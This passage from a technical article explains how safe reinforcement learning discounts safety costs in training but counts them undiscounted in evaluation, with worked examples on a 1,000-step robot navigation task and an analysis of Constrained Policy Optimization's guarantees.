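# Discounted training costs and undiscounted evaluation in deep safe reinforcement learning

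## How safe reinforcement learning adds up cost

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a cost, a number that records safety violations, and must keep the total cost under a level that a person has set. Because the agent receives a cost at every step, that person also has to decide how to combine these costs into one total. Most of the theory, and most of the neural networks that predict cost during training, give a violation less weight the later it comes, while the usual benchmarks give every violation in a run the same weight. An agent can therefore satisfy the limit under one way of counting and exceed it under the other.

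*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of test environments. One example uses a small simulated robot called Point, which moves on a flat plane, with one actuator to turn it and another to drive it forwards or backwards. Its task is to reach a goal area while avoiding hazards, which are marked by circles on the ground. Each time it reaches the goal, a new one appears elsewhere. The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it senses into a choice of action, usually with some randomness. An *episode* is one run, here 1,000 steps long, starting from a newly shuffled layout. The robot earns *reward* for approaching and reaching goals. It incurs a *cost* of 1 on each step when it does something unsafe, such as standing in a hazard, and 0 otherwise. The *budget*, written d, is the limit on expected cost. Ray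 and colleagues set it at 25, so the robot may be in hazards for up to 25 of its 1,000 steps, on average over many episodes.

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. Ray and colleagues object that the designer cannot know before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. With a budget, the designer sets the safety requirement directly and does not have to guess a penalty.

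The formal version of this set-up is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and one or more cost functions, each with its own budget. With a single cost, the problem is to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

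where $J_R$ is the policy's expected total reward and $J_C$ its expected total cost. The word "expected" matters here. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, such a constraint does not guarantee that every single run stays within d, and experimenters can only estimate the expectation by averaging over a finite number of runs. The average can also hide a good deal. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where budgets vary between deployments, one method had a lower mean cost than another on a simulated running task and still went over its budget more often, in 15.8% of episodes against 12.3%.

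### Discounted cost, episode cost and average cost

The definition of a CMDP does not specify how to compute the total cost $J_C$. The rule for computing it is called the *criterion*, and three criteria cover most work in the field. In the formulas below, $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$.

*Discounted cost* multiplies each cost by a power of the discount factor γ, a number below 1:

$$J_C^{\gamma}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t\right].$$

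With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a violation at the start counts as 1 and a violation 100 steps later counts as about 0.37. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) discounts costs this way in its constraint, and many later papers do the same.

In some problems, the discount factor is part of the problem itself. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes two such cases for reward, and both apply to cost as well. In the first, a later unit is worth less, as with money that could earn interest. In the second, something outside the agent's control may end the process at any moment, such as someone switching the robot off or an engine failing. If the chance of ending is 1−γ at every step, the expected undiscounted sum up to the random end equals the discounted sum. Discounted cost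 is then the natural measure of harm, because a violation planned for step 500 may never take place. The equality requires the same chance of ending in every state, so it does not hold for a robot that breaks down more often inside hazards than outside them.

*Episode cost* is the plain sum over an episode of T steps:

$$J_C^{T}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t\right].$$

This criterion suits a task of known length in which a unit of cost does the same damage whenever it occurs. For example, a watt-hour drawn in the last minute drains a battery as much as one drawn in the first. Ray and colleagues argue similarly that, for hazards, equal sums of cost typically mean equal safety risk. When the length of a run is not fixed, theorists use a related criterion, the expected sum of costs until the process enters some final set of states. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with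 Total Expected Cost Criteria* studies this version.

*Average cost* is the expected cost per step in the long run:

$$\bar{J}_C(\pi) = \lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} c_t\right].$$

The long-run average cost suits systems that run without a natural end and settle quickly into a steady pattern. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, had in mind communication networks and computers, whose operators might want to limit how often they crash. These systems handle so many messages or jobs in a short time that discounting over their useful life is negligible. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) applies the criterion to continuing tasks and also tracks how much violation builds up while the agent is learning. The weakness of a long-run average is that costs in any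 finite period at the beginning don't affect it. A robot that spends its first thousand steps in a hazard and then incurs no further cost has an average cost of zero.

The choice of criterion can change which policy is best. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) gives a small example with rewards. From the starting state, an agent can take a short route to a small steady reward, a longer route to a much larger one, or a slightly longer route still to one that is larger again. Over five steps, only the short route yields any reward, a total of 6. Discounting with γ = 0.9 gives 16.2 for the short route, 59.0 for the middle one and 58.5 for the longest, so the middle route is best. The longest route has the highest long-run average, at 11 per step. The parameters matter as much as the type of formula. With a horizon of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.2, the middle route has the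 highest plain sum and the short route has the highest discounted sum. The same can happen with costs, so a policy that satisfies a constraint under one criterion may violate it under another.

Episode cost is a more natural measure than discounted cost for the Point robot, because its episodes always last 1,000 steps, nothing switches it off at random, and a hazard is as dangerous at the end of a run as at the start. Dewanto and Gallagher would call any γ in this task artificial, meaning that it is added for the convenience of the learning method and is not part of the environment.

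### Why deep methods discount anyway

Discounting is convenient partly because it keeps the infinite sum finite. If an agent runs forever and keeps incurring cost, the undiscounted sum grows without limit, and two policies whose totals are both infinite cannot be ranked. If the cost per step is at most 1, the discounted sum never exceeds 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99. Finite episodes also keep the undiscounted sum finite, but the remaining cost then depends on how many steps are left. A predictor therefore needs the time as well as the state as input, and the best action in a given state can change as the end approaches. Kaelbling and colleagues regard the discounted model's easier mathematics as a dominant reason for the attention it has received.

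Another reason concerns how agents learn to predict cost. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks for the policy and for these predictions, and a *cost critic* is a network that estimates the future cost of following the current policy from a given state, or from a given state and action. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, define it in the usual way, as the expected discounted sum of costs from the present step onwards. A common training method does not wait for the end of the run to see what that sum was. It moves the prediction towards a target made of the cost just observed and the critic's own prediction for the next step:

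$$Q_C(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow c_t + \gamma\, Q_C(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}).$$

This is a Bellman update, and for γ below 1 its exact form, which averages over all possible next steps, is a contraction. If two sets of predictions differ by at most 10 in any state, then with γ = 0.99 they differ by at most 9.9 after one update and about 9.8 after two. With repeated updates, all starting guesses converge to the same answer. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on the same property to show that the discounted equation for its measure of safety has a unique bounded solution. At γ = 1 the differences are no longer guaranteed to shrink, and errors can pass from state to state indefinitely. Neural networks only approximate the update, so a γ below 1 does not guarantee stable training, but it seems to help. *SaFormer* (2023) reports that two comparison methods built on such critics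 became extremely unstable when the discount factor for cost was 1.

Discounting also makes estimates less noisy. An action usually has little effect on what happens hundreds of steps later, yet in a plain sum those later steps add as much random variation as the next few. If the costs at different steps were independent and had equal variance, the plain sum over 1,000 steps would have 1,000 times the variance of a single step. The discounted sum with γ = 0.99 would have $1/(1-\gamma^2)$ times that variance, or about 50 times. However, discounting introduces a systematic error when an action causes harm much later, because the discounted estimate leaves out most of that harm.

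The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly how far ahead costs carry substantial weight. It is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999, and it equals the average lifetime of a process that stops with probability 1−γ at each step. Costs beyond the horizon still count. With γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the weight in the infinite sum, and the remaining 37% is spread over later steps, each with less weight than the one before.

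### From predicted cost to a change in behaviour

A cost critic only predicts. To change the policy, an algorithm needs to know which actions make matters worse, and for this it uses the *cost advantage*,

$$A_C(s,a) = Q_C(s,a) - V_C(s),$$

where $Q_C(s,a)$ is the predicted future cost after taking action a in state s and $V_C(s)$ is the predicted future cost of the policy's usual behaviour there. A positive value means that the action brings more cost than usual. If the critic discounts, the cost advantage does too, and an action whose harm lies far beyond the effective horizon looks almost harmless.

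The algorithm must also decide how much reward to give up for a reduction in cost. Many methods leave this to a *Lagrange multiplier*, a penalty weight λ that is never negative and that adjusts itself during training. The policy tries to increase

$$J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_C(\pi) - d\bigr),$$

while λ rises whenever measured cost exceeds the budget and falls when cost is below it. The idea is older than deep learning. Beutler and Ross already solved their average-cost problem by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward at each step, which turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one.

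That trick helps explain why the constraint includes γ. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the discounted constraint as one of the most popular formulations, partly because it has the same structure as the usual reward objective. When reward and cost share a discount factor, the value of "reward plus a multiple of cost" equals the value of the reward plus the same multiple of the value of the cost, so existing algorithms and proofs carry over with little change. The definition of a CMDP does not require a shared discount factor, and *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discounts the reward but not the cost. But discounted constraints are still in use, as in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which compares the budget with discounted future cost.

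### The mismatch

In much of deep safe reinforcement learning, researchers write the constraint and train the cost critic with γ below 1, but compute the published safety score with γ equal to 1, as the average undiscounted sum of costs per episode. They often use the same budget d for both. Since costs are not negative, an expected discounted cost of at most 25 is easier to meet than an expected episode cost of at most 25 over the same episode. How much easier depends on γ, the length of the episode and when the violations happen.

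The terms used in the literature make it easy to miss whether costs are discounted. Zhang and colleagues use "episodic constraint" for a limit on cost over the whole trajectory, and recommend it for quantities such as total energy consumption, but their formula is an infinite discounted sum. The survey by Wachi and colleagues classifies PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used method that combines a standard policy-learning algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier, under the discounted constraint. But Ray and colleagues, whom the survey cites for the method, stated their optimisation problem without a discount. To know what a given budget means, a reader has to check the formula and often the code.

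Discounted and undiscounted cost constraints are equivalent when the budget is zero. Discounting shrinks a positive cost but never reduces it to zero, so a policy with an expected discounted cost of zero also has an expected episode cost of zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this equivalence to replace the requirement that the agent never enter an unsafe state with a discounted constraint whose budget is zero, without weakening the requirement. The paper notes that most earlier work sets budgets above zero. With those budgets, the timing of violations can affect whether a policy meets the discounted constraint.

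## A worked case: cost late in a 1,000-step episode

This example uses the Point robot's task, which has 1,000-step episodes, a cost of 0 or 1 per step and a budget of 25. Suppose a designer puts this budget, unchanged, into a discounted constraint with γ = 0.99. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use the same episode length, budget and discount factor, training their critics on discounted cost and evaluating the finished policies by undiscounted totals. The example follows the constraint as papers write it, although released code sometimes leaves out the step weights. Most of the policies below have violations at fixed times to keep the arithmetic simple, so their expected cost is also the cost of every run.

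### The weight of each step

The discounted cost formula counts steps from 0, so the first step has weight 1 and the last has weight $0.99^{999}$, or about 0.00004. A violation on the last step uses up about 1/23,000 as much of the budget as one on the first.

The total weight of all the steps is a geometric sum. Call it S. Multiplying S by γ shifts every term along by one place, so S − γS leaves only the first term minus the one after the last, and

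$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t = \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}.$$

For the example this is 99.996. A robot that stands in a hazard for the entire episode has an episode cost of 1,000 but a discounted cost of just under 100. The same subtraction gives the weight of any block of steps, from step a up to but not including step b:

$$\sum_{t=a}^{b-1}\gamma^t = \frac{\gamma^a-\gamma^b}{1-\gamma}.$$

The first 500 steps have a combined weight of 99.34 and the last 500 have 0.65, or 0.65% of the total. A robot could avoid every hazard in the first half, spend the second half inside one, and have a discounted cost of 0.65. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* measures the horizon by the number of steps that hold half the weight in the infinite sum, which is ln 2 / ln(1/γ). For γ = 0.99 that is 69 steps, or about 7% of the episode.

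### How many violations the budget allows

Suppose first that the robot has the same probability p of being in a hazard on every step. Its discounted cost is p times 99.996, which reaches 25 when p is about 0.25. The discounted constraint therefore allows about 250 violations per episode, ten times the intended number. The usual formula for converting a budget uses the same calculation, and *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) derives the formula by assuming that violations occur uniformly over the episode.

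Now suppose that all the violations come at the start. If the robot is in a hazard for the first k steps, its discounted cost is

$$\frac{1-0.99^k}{0.01},$$

which is at most 25 as long as $0.99^k$ is at least 0.75. Taking logarithms gives k ≤ 28.6. After 28 violations the discounted cost is 24.5, and the 29th takes it to 25.3, over the budget. Early violations therefore count for nearly as much as they would without discounting, and the constraint is only slightly looser than intended.

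If all the violations come at the end, in the last m steps, the discounted cost is

$$\frac{0.99^{1000-m}-0.99^{1000}}{0.01}.$$

This is at most 25 when $0.99^{1000-m}$ is at most 0.25004, which requires at least 138 steps before the first violation. The robot can then spend the remaining 862 steps in hazards, at a discounted cost of 24.98. Starting one step earlier would raise the cost to 25.2.

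No other timing allows more violations than putting them all at the end of the episode, because moving a violation from an earlier step to a later step without one lowers the discounted cost and leaves the episode cost unchanged. By the same reasoning, violations at the start use up the budget soonest. A policy that just meets the discounted constraint may therefore have an episode cost anywhere from about 28 to about 862, depending only on when its violations happen.

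Tetteh and Fleming's experiments give some idea of where real policies fall in this range. They ran one trained policy per task for 40 episodes and plotted the cost as it built up. In navigation tasks, where a robot moves among hazards, the episodes with the highest cost accumulated violations over substantial portions of the run. This suggests that 250 is a better guide to such tasks than 862, though the evidence is limited because it comes from a single policy per task.

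On PointGoal1, a later version of the Point robot's goal task, three of the methods that Tetteh and Fleming tested had mean episode costs between 47 and 52, about twice the budget of 25. If those violations were equally likely on every step, the discounted cost would be only about 5. The worst tenth of the episodes had average costs of 110 to 134, which would be 11 to 13 after the same discounting. All of these discounted costs would be within a limit of 25.

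### Two policies in opposite order

Consider two policies for the same robot. Policy A drives through a hazard at the beginning and is in it for the first 20 steps, after which it never enters one again. Policy B stays clear for 600 steps and spends the last 400 in hazards. The formulas above give:

| | Discounted cost, γ = 0.99 | Episode cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Policy A | 18.2 | 20 |
| Policy B | 0.24 | 400 |

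Both policies meet the discounted constraint, but B's episode cost is 16 times the budget. The ranking of the policies also reverses, since A's discounted cost is 77 times B's but B's episode cost is 20 times A's. A smaller discounted budget would not help, because any limit low enough to exclude B would also exclude A. A limit of 1, for instance, would exclude A but still allow B.

The constraints do agree in one direction. If costs are never negative, then a policy that meets a budget on episode cost also meets the same budget on discounted cost over the same T steps. To prove it, note that $\gamma^t$ is at most 1, so $\gamma^t c_t \le c_t$ at every step. Adding up the steps and taking the expectation gives

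$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c_t\right] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c_t\right] \le d.$$

Policy B shows that the converse is false. The proof requires costs to be nonnegative, because discounting a later negative cost could raise the total. It also requires the discounted sum to end by step 999, because a longer sum could include violations that the episode cost leaves out.

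A weaker converse does hold. No step has a weight below $\gamma^{T-1}$, so episode cost is at most discounted cost divided by $\gamma^{T-1}$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses the same inequality to bound the chance that a robot ever leaves a safe region. With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, the bound is useless because a discounted cost of 25 guarantees only that episode cost is at most about 573,000, but it can never exceed 1,000 anyway.

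*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) bounds the probability of a violation up to a chosen step k. Any violation by then adds at least $\gamma^k$ to the discounted cost, so if the expected discounted cost is at most $\delta\gamma^k$, the probability of a violation by step k is at most δ. With this bound, keeping that probability to at most 10% through step 100 requires a discounted budget of about 0.037. Covering the whole episode requires a budget of about 0.000004, which in practice leaves no room for violations at any time.

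### An episode that may end at any step

These numbers are easier to understand if we read the discount as the random ending described earlier, where the episode has a 1−γ chance, here 1%, of stopping after each step. Step t then happens with probability $\gamma^t$, so the expected total cost equals the discounted cost.

Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, prove the result for rewards and trace it to Cyrus Derman's 1970 work. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) accordingly treats discounted problems as having a finite horizon of random length, and notes that people often mistake them for infinite-horizon problems.

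With γ = 0.99, these imagined episodes last 100 steps on average. Only 0.66% of them reach the second half of the real episode, and about one in 23,000 reaches the last step. Under policy B, about one in 416 lasts until the violations begin. Those episodes incur 98 violations on average, so B's discounted cost is 98/416, or 0.24. In the actual task, every episode reaches step 600 and B incurs all 400 violations. The agent in effect plans for about 100 steps but is evaluated over 1,000.

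Training does not necessarily correct for this. In Tetteh and Fleming's method, critic training does not treat the 1,000-step cut-off as the end of the episode. The critic therefore predicts cost as though the run continued, and only the discount limits how far ahead its predictions reach.

Ribera Borrell and colleagues point out that the equivalence holds only for averages. Policy B's cost is 400 in every real run. In the imagined episodes, its cost is usually 0 and occasionally large, so a discounted cost of 0.24 doesn't describe a typical run of either kind.

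### When an agent gains by waiting

A late violation uses less of the budget than an early one, but whether the agent benefits also depends on whether it discounts reward. Suppose each unsafe step lets the robot take a short cut that earns one extra unit of reward on that step. If the agent maximises undiscounted reward under the discounted cost constraint, it should take as many short cuts as the budget allows. One short cut on the first step uses as much of the budget as about 100 around step 460. The agent can therefore take 28 short cuts at the start of the episode or 862 at the end, so its best plan is to avoid hazards for 138 steps and ignore them after that.

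This advantage disappears if reward and cost have the same discount factor. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the agent then maximises the discounted sum of reward minus λ times cost, as Paternain and colleagues show, and the same weight $\gamma^t$ multiplies both terms at each step. A short cut is worth taking if its extra reward exceeds λ, whether at step 10 or step 900. A discounted budget of 25 yields 25 units of discounted reward whenever the robot uses it. Waiting improves only the undiscounted reward, which experimenters such as Tetteh and Fleming report.

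The incentive returns if cost has a lower discount factor than reward. Wachi and colleagues give cost its own discount factor in their general formulation. With discount factors of 0.999 for reward and 0.99 for cost, a short cut at step 500 earns about 92 times as much discounted reward per unit of budget as one on the first step.

The problem also returns when the reward comes before the harm, even if reward and cost share the same discount factor. An action that earns one unit of reward now and causes a violation 100 steps later uses only 0.37 units of budget. If the violation comes 500 steps later, about 152 such actions use as much budget as one that causes an immediate violation. A robot may face this choice when it earns reward for driving towards a distant goal and meets the hazards only on arrival.

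To wait deliberately, a policy also needs some way to track time. A policy that acts only on what the robot senses around it cannot count 138 steps unless something in its surroundings changes as the episode goes on. But violations can also come late without being planned, for example because the hazards are far from the starting point. The constraint then gives the agent little reason to avoid these violations.

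*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which discounting leads an agent to put off a cost forever. The agent has no budget and minimises total cost. It starts at position 0 on a line and can stop for good at the goal, position 5. A move from position x costs x + 1, so walking to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The agent can also push against the wall at position 0, which costs 1 per step and leaves it where it is. Without discounting, pushing forever has infinite cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, pushing forever costs 10 and the walk costs about 11.4, so an agent minimising discounted cost never leaves. With a factor of 0.99, pushing forever costs 100 and the walk costs less than 15, so the agent walks to the goal.

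### When the difference is small

Raising γ has a similar effect in the 1,000-step example. With γ = 0.999 the effective horizon is as long as the episode, and the main figures change as follows:

| | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | No discount |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weight of the last step | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 1 |
| Total weight of all steps | 100 | 632 | 1,000 |
| Share of weight in the second half | 0.65% | 37.7% | 50% |
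| Violations allowed, equally likely on every step | 250 | 39.5 | 25 |
| Violations allowed, all at the start | 28 | 25 | 25 |
| Violations allowed, all at the end | 862 | 65 | 25 |
| Cost of policy A | 18.2 | 19.8 | 20 |
| Cost of policy B | 0.24 | 181 | 400 |

Policy B now fails the discounted constraint by a wide margin, and A has the lower cost under both criteria. The budget is still looser than intended. If violations are equally likely on every step, the robot can exceed the limit of 25 by more than half and still pass. If they all come at the end, it can have 65 violations and pass. The two constraints are therefore not interchangeable even when the effective horizon equals the episode length.

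How far episode cost can exceed discounted cost depends on T(1−γ), the episode length divided by the effective horizon. With 1,000 steps, this product is 10 for γ = 0.99 and 1 for γ = 0.999. If it is much smaller than 1, even the last step keeps most of its weight. With γ = 0.9999 the product is 0.1, the last step has a weight of 0.90, and a policy with a discounted cost of 25 cannot have an episode cost above 27.6. Shortening the episode to 100 steps with γ = 0.999 also gives a product of 0.1, so episode cost again exceeds discounted cost by at most about 10%.

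Mestres and colleagues find the same dependence when the requirement is a probability. They want a robot to leave its safe region at any time from step 0 to step T with probability at most δ. They replace this with a discounted limit on unsafe steps, after dividing δ equally among the steps. The true probability can then exceed δ by at most a fraction

$$\frac{T(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma^T}.$$

For T = 1,000, the bound on the excess is about 5.5% with γ = 0.9999 and 136% with γ = 0.999. With γ = 0.99 it is too large to be useful. Setting γ to 1 would remove the excess, but Mestres and colleagues report that a value below 1 worked better in their experiments.

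## Constrained Policy Optimization (2017): a guarantee on discounted cost

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is an algorithm for training neural-network policies under a limit on discounted cost. Achiam and colleagues presented it as the first general-purpose method of its kind to guarantee that the policy stays close to the limit after every update. This matters for robots that learn in the real world, because they can do damage during training. But the guarantee applies only to discounted cost. The experiments all use γ = 0.995, an effective horizon of 200 steps, although some of the tasks run for 500 or 1,000 steps.

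### How CPO changes a policy

CPO runs the current policy, π_k, to collect a batch of experience and then uses that batch to compute a slightly different policy. The difficulty is that it must judge whether the new policy will meet the budget before running it. An exact formula relates the discounted costs of the two policies:

$$J_C^{\gamma}(\pi') - J_C^{\gamma}(\pi_k) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right].$$

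The right-hand side is 200 times the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in the states it visits. The distribution $d^{\pi'}$ weights each visit by $\gamma^t$, so a state the robot reaches on step 500 counts about 8% as much as one at the start.

CPO does not know which states the new policy will visit, so it substitutes the states that the old policy visited. The result is a *surrogate* constraint, which CPO can estimate from the existing batch:

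$$J_C^{\gamma}(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right] \le d.$$

For example, if the current policy has a discounted cost of 8 and the budget is 10, the new policy's average cost advantage can be at most 0.01, because 200 times 0.01 equals the remaining 2 units.

The surrogate is accurate for small policy changes but becomes less reliable as the old and new policies visit different states. CPO therefore keeps the new policy inside a *trust region*, where the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, is at most δ on average over states. Among the policies that satisfy both this limit and the cost constraint, CPO looks for the one with the highest expected reward advantage.

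Solving this problem exactly would take too long for a network with thousands of parameters. CPO instead approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the parameters and the KL divergence as a quadratic one. With a single constraint, the simplified problem has an explicit solution. If cost is so far below the budget that no update within the trust region could reach it, CPO ignores the constraint and improves reward. If an update could reach the budget, CPO calculates the Lagrange multiplier that keeps predicted cost within it. CPO calculates this multiplier from scratch at each update, whereas the Lagrangian methods described earlier adjust theirs gradually.

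Sometimes a bad update leaves cost so high that no change within the trust region could bring it back under the budget. CPO then takes a *recovery step*, which ignores reward and reduces cost as much as the trust region allows.

Because of these simplifications, a proposed change may still break the surrogate constraint. CPO checks for this with a *backtracking line search*, which tries the full change first and then shorter and shorter versions until the batch estimates satisfy the conditions.

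### The worst-case bound

Even a policy that satisfies the surrogate constraint exactly can exceed the budget, because the surrogate uses the old policy's states. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the excess, which they call Proposition 2:

$$J_C^{\gamma}(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \epsilon_C = \max_s\left|\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{k+1}}\left[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\right]\right|.$$

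Here $\epsilon_C$ is the size of the new policy's expected cost advantage in the state where it is largest.

The proof first uses the trust region to limit how much the two policies' action probabilities can differ. With δ = 0.01, the probability of any set of actions can differ by at most about 7 percentage points, averaged over states. A different action can lead the robot to different states, and the discounted effect can build up over 1/(1−γ) steps, which explains one factor of 1/(1−γ) in the bound. The other factor is already in the surrogate, where it converts an average per state into a total.

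With the paper's settings, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the last term is about 5,600 times $\epsilon_C$. If each step costs at most 1, discounted cost cannot exceed 200. With a budget of 10, the bound is therefore uninformative unless $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.034, and it guarantees an excess over the budget of at most 1 only if $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.0002. An action that soon causes one extra violation has a cost advantage of nearly 1. Averaging over the new policy's actions makes $\epsilon_C$ smaller than that, but $\epsilon_C$ is a maximum over all states, including those the robot rarely visits.

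Shrinking the trust region tightens the bound slowly, since a δ 100 times smaller reduces the excess only tenfold. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, extend CPO to limit the probability of a high total cost, and note that the bound loosens as the discount factor for cost approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks. They also point out that neither their analysis nor the original accounts for errors in estimating costs and advantages from sample runs. These errors may be considerable in the longest of CPO's tasks, where each batch contains only about 50 full-length runs. The bound also assumes that the new policy solves the surrogate problem, so it does not cover recovery steps.

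Achiam and colleagues also describe an update with a stronger guarantee. If the initial policy is within the budget, every later policy is too. The update subtracts a penalty for moving away from the old policy, large enough to cover the worst-case error. But for discount factors near 1, the penalty is so large that the policy might hardly change. CPO gives up this guarantee to make larger updates.

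All of these results limit discounted cost and say nothing direct about episode cost.

### The difference in the paper's tasks

The experiments use two kinds of task. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running around a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 on each step outside a safe band narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The robots are a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid, and the experiments include every combination of robot and task except the humanoid in Gather.

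The table gives each task's run length and budget. The last two columns convert the budget into episode cost for a policy that just meets the discounted constraint, assuming no step costs more than 1.

| Task | Steps | Budget d | Episode cost, violations evenly spread | Episode cost, violations all at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 5 | 5.6–5.8 | 6.3–6.8 |
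| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 | 27 | 95 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 427 |

In Point-Gather, discounting makes almost no difference, because even the last of the 15 steps keeps 93% of its weight. In Ant-Circle, the 500 steps have a combined weight of only 184, so evenly spaced violations can reach 27 before their discounted cost reaches 10. In Humanoid-Circle, the combined weight is 199, and the undiscounted episode cost can be five times the budget, again with even spacing. Even spacing seems a reasonable guess for the Circle tasks, because a robot that keeps running laps can cross the boundary repeatedly. The figures for Ant-Gather may be too high, because a run ends early if the ant falls.

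### A safety margin from predicted violations

In every task except Point-Gather, Achiam and colleagues apply the budget to an increased cost, $C^+ = C + \Delta$. Δ comes from a neural network that predicts the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, 5 in Point-Circle and 20 in the other three tasks. Adding Δ leaves a margin for the algorithm's approximation errors. Δ also rises earlier and more smoothly than a cost that jumps from 0 to 1.

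The conversions to 27 and 50 therefore apply to the sum of $C^+$, and the number of actual violations would be lower. If the predictions in Humanoid-Circle were perfect, a single isolated unsafe step would add 1 for itself and up to 1 for each of the 20 steps before it, for a total of about 21. An undiscounted $C^+$ total of 50 could then come from only two or three isolated violations, or from about 25 unsafe steps if the robot stayed outside the band for a long stretch, since each of those steps would add about 2. The margin could outweigh the effect of discounting, but its size depends on how violations cluster and how well the network predicts them.

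It also does little to correct the low weight of late violations. A violation on step 900 starts to add cost on step 880, where the weight is still only 0.012. The margin is small in Ant-Gather because the experimenters multiply Δ by 0.01.

### Results

Achiam and colleagues trained each method on each task with five random seeds for the point mass and ten for the other robots. They compared CPO with primal-dual optimisation (PDO), a Lagrangian method, and gave PDO the same trust region and line search to make the comparison fair. They also ran TRPO, which has the same kind of trust region but no cost constraint. It exceeded the cost limits, so the tasks involve a real conflict between reward and safety.

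CPO kept the constrained cost close to the limit in all five tasks, and almost exactly at it in the two point-mass tasks. PDO usually met the constraint by the end of training but often overshot or overcorrected on the way. In Ant-Circle, PDO stayed roughly within the limit until about update 350, when the ant learned to run and cost rose faster than the multiplier could respond. Starting PDO's multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 kept the point mass within its limits but could greatly reduce its reward.

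In another comparison, on Ant-Circle, a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of cost led to policies with very high cost, while a penalty of 5 led to policies that never learned to earn reward. This result supports Ray and colleagues' objection to fixed penalties.

The paper also measured the original cost, without the added predictions, in Ant-Circle and Ant-Gather. Training on $C^+$ made up for almost all of CPO's approximation error. Even without $C^+$, CPO came close to meeting the constraint.

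It is unclear whether these measurements are discounted. The paper defines a policy's "constraint return" as a discounted sum and labels the plotted quantity as a return, which suggests that the curves are discounted too. Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the discounted definition and confirms that the main graphs show the $C^+$ return. But neither work explains how the experimenters computed this return from finite runs, or how the algorithm computes the measured cost that it compares with d at each update. The answers depend on how the released code adds up costs.

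Whether the costs are discounted would change what the results mean for the longer tasks. If the Humanoid-Circle curve is an undiscounted sum, a value of 10 means an episode total of 10. If it is discounted and the costs are evenly spread, a value of 10 means a total of about 50. And if the algorithm compares an undiscounted sum with the budget d, it pushes the episode total towards d, although the theory is about discounted cost. For Point-Gather, the results mean nearly the same thing either way.

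### A second parameter that shortens the view

CPO estimates cost advantages with a technique called generalised advantage estimation, which combines observed costs with the cost critic's predictions. It measures how far each step departs from the critic's prediction and adds up these errors:

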